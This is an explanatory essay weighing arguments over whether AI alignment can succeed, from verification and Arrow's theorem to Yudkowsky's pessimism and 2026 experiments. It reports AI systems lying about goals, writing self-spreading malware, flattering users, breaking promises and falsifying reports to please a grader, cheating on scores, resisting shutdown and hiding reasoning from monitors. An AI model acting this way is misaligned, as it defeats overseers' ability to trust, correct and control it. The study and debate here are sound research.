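None of the undecidability results rules out a verifier that is probably right. If a system passes three million randomly chosen tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, because a system that failed once in a million uses would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. This calculation does not depend on how the system works or how long its inputs are.

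Großmann answers that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion uses. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, would fail about every 11.6 days. Großmann adds that a failure may spread, for example if an AI system copies itself to other computers.

How much this matters depends on the harm each failure does. A thousand failures are a nuisance if the system recommends restaurants, but could kill many people if it sets drug doses. Engineers can also add a second safeguard, and if it catches 99.9% of the failures, only about one of the thousand gets through. But if the safeguard fails in the same cases as the system, it may catch almost none of them.

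Random tests are also a poor guide to what happens when somebody is looking for a failure. Perhaps only one random prompt in a trillion would defeat a chatbot's safety training, but once a user finds that prompt and posts it online, thousands of people can use it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore argues that alignment researchers must put a limit on the worst outcomes, not just measure average performance, and that the 0.1% of cases a system failed are more informative than its score of 99.9%. The AI system might itself search for gaps in its rules, in which case even a very low failure rate in random tests would offer little reassurance.

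### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, which Großmann discusses as a counterargument to his own view. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that bounds the probability of an unacceptable one.

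Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The world model describes rainfall, the river and the gates, and the specification requires that water never flow over the top. The verifier might then prove that, according to the model, the probability of water flowing over the top is less than one in 100,000 per year. The developers don't have to solve the halting problem, because they can choose a controller simple enough to analyse.

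The guarantee is only as good as the rainfall model and the specification. The model might omit a rare kind of storm, much as the designers of Castle Bravo omitted the reactions of lithium-7. The specification might not mention the village downstream, in which case the controller could meet it by opening all the gates and flooding the village.

Such mistakes occur in practice. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings. The software worked largely as its designers had specified, but they had let it rely on one sensor at a time, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

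Großmann objects that an accurate enough world model is itself a strong assumption, especially in open and changing environments. Engineers have good models of water and concrete, but a world model for a chatbot that gives medical or political advice would have to predict what millions of readers do with the chatbot's answers. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks more promising for controllers of physical equipment than for general-purpose assistants, unless somebody finds a much better way to model people.

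### Combining many people's values

Even a perfect verifier would need a standard to check against. Großmann argues that "human values" do not provide one, because people disagree and their values change, partly under the influence of AI systems. He cites Peter Eckersley, who used impossibility results about collective choice to argue in 2018 that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. This argument would apply even if developers had unlimited computing power and could build and verify any system they liked.

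The best-known result of this kind is Arrow's theorem. Suppose that two or more people each rank at least three options, and that a rule must turn every possible combination of their rankings into a single group ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on any third option.
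- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting shows the problem. Suppose three people vote on whether a chatbot should answer a question about a risky home remedy, answer with a warning, or refuse.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Answer | Warn | Refuse |
| Ben | Warn | Refuse | Answer |
| Cal | Refuse | Answer | Warn |

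Ann and Cal prefer answering to warning, Ann and Ben prefer warning to refusing, and Ben and Cal prefer refusing to answering. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they do not yield a ranking.

Each of Arrow's assumptions suggests a way around the theorem. One is that the rule receives only rankings, so it cannot take into account how strongly people feel. Suppose people instead give each option up to 10 points. If Ann gives answering, warning and refusing 10, 8 and 0 points, Ben gives them 0, 10 and 4, and Cal gives them 5, 4 and 10, then warning wins clearly with 22 points, against 15 for answering and 14 for refusing. This method requires that one person's points mean the same as another's, and people may exaggerate to get their way.

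The theorem also requires the rule to work for every combination of rankings. In many disputes the options lie on a scale, and everybody prefers options closer to their own favourite. Majority voting then produces no circles, and with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. Ann and Ben fit this pattern on the scale from answering to refusing, but Cal does not, because he prefers both extremes to the compromise.

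A group can also drop the second condition and award two points for each first choice and one for each second. This always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, but adding an option that has no chance of winning can change which of the others comes first. Or the group can give up on a shared ranking, for example by agreeing only on what no chatbot may do and letting each user decide the rest.

Arrow's theorem applies to parliaments as much as to AI systems. Parliaments still pass laws, using procedures that violate at least one of the theorem's conditions, and most citizens accept the results. The theorem refutes the idea that developers could find a rule for combining everyone's rankings that nobody can reasonably object to, but it does not prevent them from aligning a system with a compromise. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed in 2025 that developers align AI systems with principles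 that come from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for one correct set of values, but replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

He also thinks that agreement on a target would not be enough, because systems that follow their instructions can still cause harm in combination with the institutions that use them. One of his examples is software that directs police patrols. More patrols in a district lead to more recorded crime there, and the software then recommends even more patrols, although each recommendation follows correctly from the records. This example supports monitoring systems after deployment, but it gives no reason to think that the system itself cannot be aligned.

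## Arguments that alignment will fail in practice

Even if no theorem rules out alignment, people could still fail at it because they lack good methods or run out of time. The best-known argument for this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives a long list of reasons why artificial general intelligence would probably kill everyone. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented the case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

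### What Yudkowsky claims

Yudkowsky argues that alignment will fail with present methods, not that it is impossible in principle. He writes that we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that work. Without it, he thinks developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system that could kill everybody. He doesn't think they can wait for better methods, because he expects five other groups to have such a system within two years of the first.

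Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Most theorems about verification stop being a practical obstacle if people tolerate a small failure rate, but this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument, because he already tolerates a much larger one.

The argument has three main premises:

1. Training selects for behaviour, so it does not settle which goals a system ends up with.
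2. A system that behaves well in training may behave differently once it is far more capable or has new options.
3. Once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody can correct a failure.

### Behaviour and goals

A page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that an AI system might pursue something other than its training target. In its example, a company trains a robot to paint a barn red. The robot may end up with a drive to see bright colours, get approving looks, or move its arm in smooth patterns, any of which could have produced a red barn. Yudkowsky and Soares then compare training to evolution, which "trained" people to reproduce. Sperm banks now offer men the chance of hundreds of offspring, but hardly any men seek this out.

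Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject this comparison between natural selection and AI training. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say will destroy the world. They argue that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every number in the network directly. They consider gradient descent more like an upbringing, in which a child surrounded by people who condemn lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. Other critics of the comparison add that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness and so could not aim for it, whereas language models learn from human writing what honesty and helpfulness are.

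These differences weaken the analogy considerably, but they do not show which goal a system acquires. A system that understands honesty can also understand what earns a high score in training. A reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues added that an AI system could be dangerous even without alien goals, as a selfish human with superhuman abilities would be.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks imperfect goals matter less than the book assumes. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he agrees that even small flaws would be a problem in a system that pursues its own long-term plans as hard as it can. He would rather developers build systems that follow instructions safely, an approach he thinks leaves much more room for error.

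Yudkowsky also expects it to be hard to build a system that lets people switch it off. A system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to cause the shutdown itself. By itself, this failure is weak evidence that no such description exists, much as the lack of a fast multiplication method before Karatsuba was weak evidence that none was possible.

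### What would count as evidence

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence from existing AI systems and make no predictions that evidence from them could refute. The supplement does list some cases in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a fictional scenario constructed by Anthropic, nine out of ten AI models acted out a willingness to kill a person who stood in their way. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.

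According to Barnett and colleagues, these behaviours are harmful but distinctly human, which is evidence against alien drives. The behaviours are also rare. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that training did not cover, and they rarely catch one planning to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly goals, because developers train for the behaviour directly. An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely under that theory than under its rival. If a chatbot would be polite 95% of the time whether it was kind or had strange drives that merely coincide with kindness in ordinary use, its politeness is not evidence for either explanation.

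Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in such a plan without specific evidence. The comparison is only partly fair, because we know from long experience that poisoners are rare, and we have no such experience with superintelligent AI systems. Still, if friendly behaviour cannot count against the theory, the theory needs independent support.

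Some defenders of the argument that alignment will fail in practice have said what evidence would make them less pessimistic. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an online discussion, an alignment researcher asked what evidence from current systems would change the pessimists' expectations. One participant named near-zero failure rates on safety tests that are within the models' abilities, or a full understanding of GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019. Either would make the optimists' plans seem more plausible to this participant, but probably not enough to change the overall verdict. Another participant warned against the first test because researchers might lower the measured failure rate without solving the underlying problem. The argument is therefore partly testable, but its defenders disagree about which tests to use.

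### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky puts most weight on the third premise. The supplement, as participants in the same discussion quote it, illustrates this premise with a colleague called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town, but his good conduct there would prove little because the townspeople could still overpower him. Similarly, an AI system may behave well only because it has no realistic chance of seizing power.

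*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses examples from space travel to argue that developers cannot rely on being able to correct their mistakes. Viking 1, an American lander on Mars, could receive new software by radio. In 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could not regain contact to fix the error. Engineers also lost contact with a later probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked and built up during eleven months of weightlessness, a condition that nobody could reproduce on Earth.

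Barnett and colleagues object that AI systems will not jump from harmless to unstoppable. They compare the stages in between to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They argue that people will see and fix problems at these stages, as OpenAI did while its models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The alignment researcher in the online discussion similarly argued that the danger could come as a surprise only if generations of AI systems hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

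A defender of the book replied that methods must still generalise even if progress is gradual. However many failures developers fix along the way, the real test comes only when a system can take over, and nobody can repeat that test. *Irretrievability* also quotes critics who accept this but think that earlier failures will be informative. One of them, Sam Marks, expects AI systems to attempt deception before they are good at it.

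Both sides agree that people will learn something before the first dangerous system. Whether they learn enough depends on how closely that system resembles the last harmless one, which nobody can measure yet. One of the space examples, Viking 1, was also a success, since it worked on Mars for six years before the update that ended its mission. Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but Viking's designers understood its physics far better than anyone understands a large neural network.

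The book's title expresses near certainty, which these premises don't support. If the conclusion needs all three, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. That would be an appalling risk, but far from a certainty. Yudkowsky would object that his list contains many separate ways to fail, any of which could be enough. He wants governments to stop the race, which would remove the deadline and bypass the problem, at least for a time, without solving it.

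### The claim that lasting control is impossible

The systems theorist Forrest Landry makes a much stronger claim, which Remmelt Ellen has explained in online posts. They argue that no method, however good, can keep a self-sustaining AI safe for people in the long run. Self-sustaining here means that machines do all the mining, manufacturing and repairs they depend on, without human help. Their argument has four steps:

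1. Machines and people need different surroundings. Making chips requires extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, and machines do better with little oxygen and water.
2. The parts of the machinery vary. Those whose effects on their surroundings happen to help them last or get copied will become more common, even if no AI system plans this.
3. No control that people build in can detect and counteract all such effects.
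4. The machinery will therefore gradually make the Earth more suitable for itself, until people can no longer live on it.

One critic suggested that the machines could move elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen replied that this is like expecting an invasive species to leave Australia, and that the machines that stayed would be enough to cause the damage. The critic then argued that a society can resist a material advantage for a long time, citing India's Hindu majority, which has declined for generations to eat cows although it easily could. Ellen answered that human societies are too different from self-sustaining machinery to serve as counterexamples.

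The third step is the weakest. Evolution needs changes that survive copying, but machines can catch changes by comparing a digital blueprint with stored originals. If one check misses one altered blueprint in a million, three independent checks miss one in 10¹⁸. The threshold theorem for quantum computers relies on the same idea. Ellen stresses that selection also acts on physical effects that the machinery does not track, and these could escape such checks. This is a reason to worry about some effects, but it does not prove that every possible control must fail.

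The claim also has no time limit, so a control system that failed after a billion years would confirm it. By then the brightening Sun will probably have made the Earth uninhabitable. The critic concluded that the argument shows at most that control is difficult in practice. Ellen replied that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be true, but a practical argument needs an estimate of how fast the change would happen, and the general mechanism of selection does not provide one.

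### Counting possible goals

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that most of the goals that could make an AI system play a friendly role would have terrible results if the system fully pursued them. The larger number of bad goals does not by itself show that training will probably produce one.

This conclusion follows only if all the goals that fit the training are about equally likely. Suppose that 1,000 goals would produce the trained behaviour and that only one of them is safe. If training is equally likely to produce each, the chance of getting the safe one is 0.1%. With the same 1,000 goals, the chance rises to 10,000/(10,000 + 999), or about 91%, if training is 10,000 times as likely to produce the safe goal as any particular unsafe one. It falls below 0.1% if training favours the unsafe goals.

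The number of goals also depends on how we describe them. "Wanting approval" is one goal, or a thousand if we count approval from each of a thousand people separately.

In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out that the same counting argument would also imply that large networks fail on new examples, since the vast majority of settings that fit a network's training examples give wrong answers to new ones. Yet networks usually do well on new examples, because training has an inductive bias and does not pick settings at random.

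Someone who rejects the counting argument still needs a reason to think that training favours the goal the developers intended. Training may instead strengthen an AI model's habit of working out what its grader wants, because that habit earns high scores on many kinds of training task.

### Whether models follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) tested this possibility experimentally. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another program, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. While the grader rewards what the developers want, a model whose goal is to follow their wishes behaves exactly like one whose goal is a high score. The experiment distinguished the two by changing the model's beliefs.

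Researchers took saved versions from different stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers. The run included only capability training, with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. These taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse.

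In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. Each figure in the table comes from about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

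The late version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, in both cases against the supposed wishes of OpenAI's leaders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, reports the same pattern in a second honesty test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report. The grader's influence also tended to grow during training across 14 programming tests that involved only style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. The other parties' influence stayed roughly level when the researchers set them against one another.

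To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's first premise, and the kind of evidence from real systems that Barnett and colleagues had found missing. It fits the counting argument less well, because the late version moved towards a particular habit that people had predicted from how training works, rather than acquiring a random goal from a vast collection.

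The results apply only to the tasks in the study and to versions of o3 that had not received safety training. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* takes the opposite view of released models, describing them as "really nice and somewhat naive" and arguing that more reinforcement learning has only made them better at following their developers' intent. Both observations can be true, since safety training may correct the habit or may only teach a model when honesty earns a good score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

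Models are also becoming harder to monitor, partly because they can take the grader into account without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

### AI agents that repair alignment failures

A second experiment supports the view that developers can find and fix problems by trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

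Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and apply it to the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score).

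The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test, which is the nth root of the product of n values. A method that closed 50%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score about 27%, and one that made no progress on just one of the tests would score zero. This kept the agents from concentrating on the easiest test. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

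For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

They also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the failures from 28 researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150.

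The repairs were far from complete. In trials on flattery, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had found a set of around 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score in an alignment audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

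These results are evidence that present methods can improve alignment somewhat, which Yudkowsky does not deny. They do not test his second and third premises, because none of the models could have done great harm and a test already existed for every failure studied. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one.

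*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI agents could make systematic errors in alignment research that neither they nor their supervisors notice, even if no agent intends any harm. Much of this research has no clear score and requires judgments that people find hard to check, such as whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. If such errors went unnoticed, developers would wrongly believe that they had succeeded.

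### Flight or cryptography

Someone who compares alignment with flight will give little weight to experts' pessimism about alignment. Newcomb was wrong about flying machines largely because he considered too few designs. There are also many ways to approach alignment, no known law of nature forbids it, and one good method could prove the pessimists wrong.

But the comparison with flight bears on whether people can ever align a powerful AI system, and Yudkowsky does not deny that they could. A forecast in 1894 that nobody would make a controlled, powered flight by 1900 would have been correct, even though flight was possible. Early aviators could also learn from crashes, and the Wrights tried other designs after Lilienthal died in a glider. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a failure that would leave no one alive to try again.

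In cryptography, claims of safety have often failed. Nearly half of the systems in Bernstein's count turned out to be weaker than required. A designer has to block every line of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. AI developers have a similar record with adversarial inputs, which people design to make a model misbehave. Researchers have broken most of the defences proposed over more than a decade.

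The analogy with cryptography is closest when strangers try to manipulate a chatbot. It is weaker when the concern is the system's own goals, because training can change what an AI system pursues, whereas a cipher's designer has no influence over what attackers want. If training works well, the system will not look for gaps in its safeguards, but if it works badly, the system may search for them more thoroughly than any human attacker.

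The history of flight is a reason to doubt anyone who says that nobody will ever align a powerful AI system. But cryptography's history also gives us reason to doubt a company that says it has aligned a particular one, especially if outsiders have had only a few weeks to look for faults. NIST gave experts years to attack new ciphers before anyone had to rely on them, and HAWK's designers could still withdraw it when an attack succeeded. Yudkowsky's third premise is that nobody could withdraw a superintelligence in the same way.
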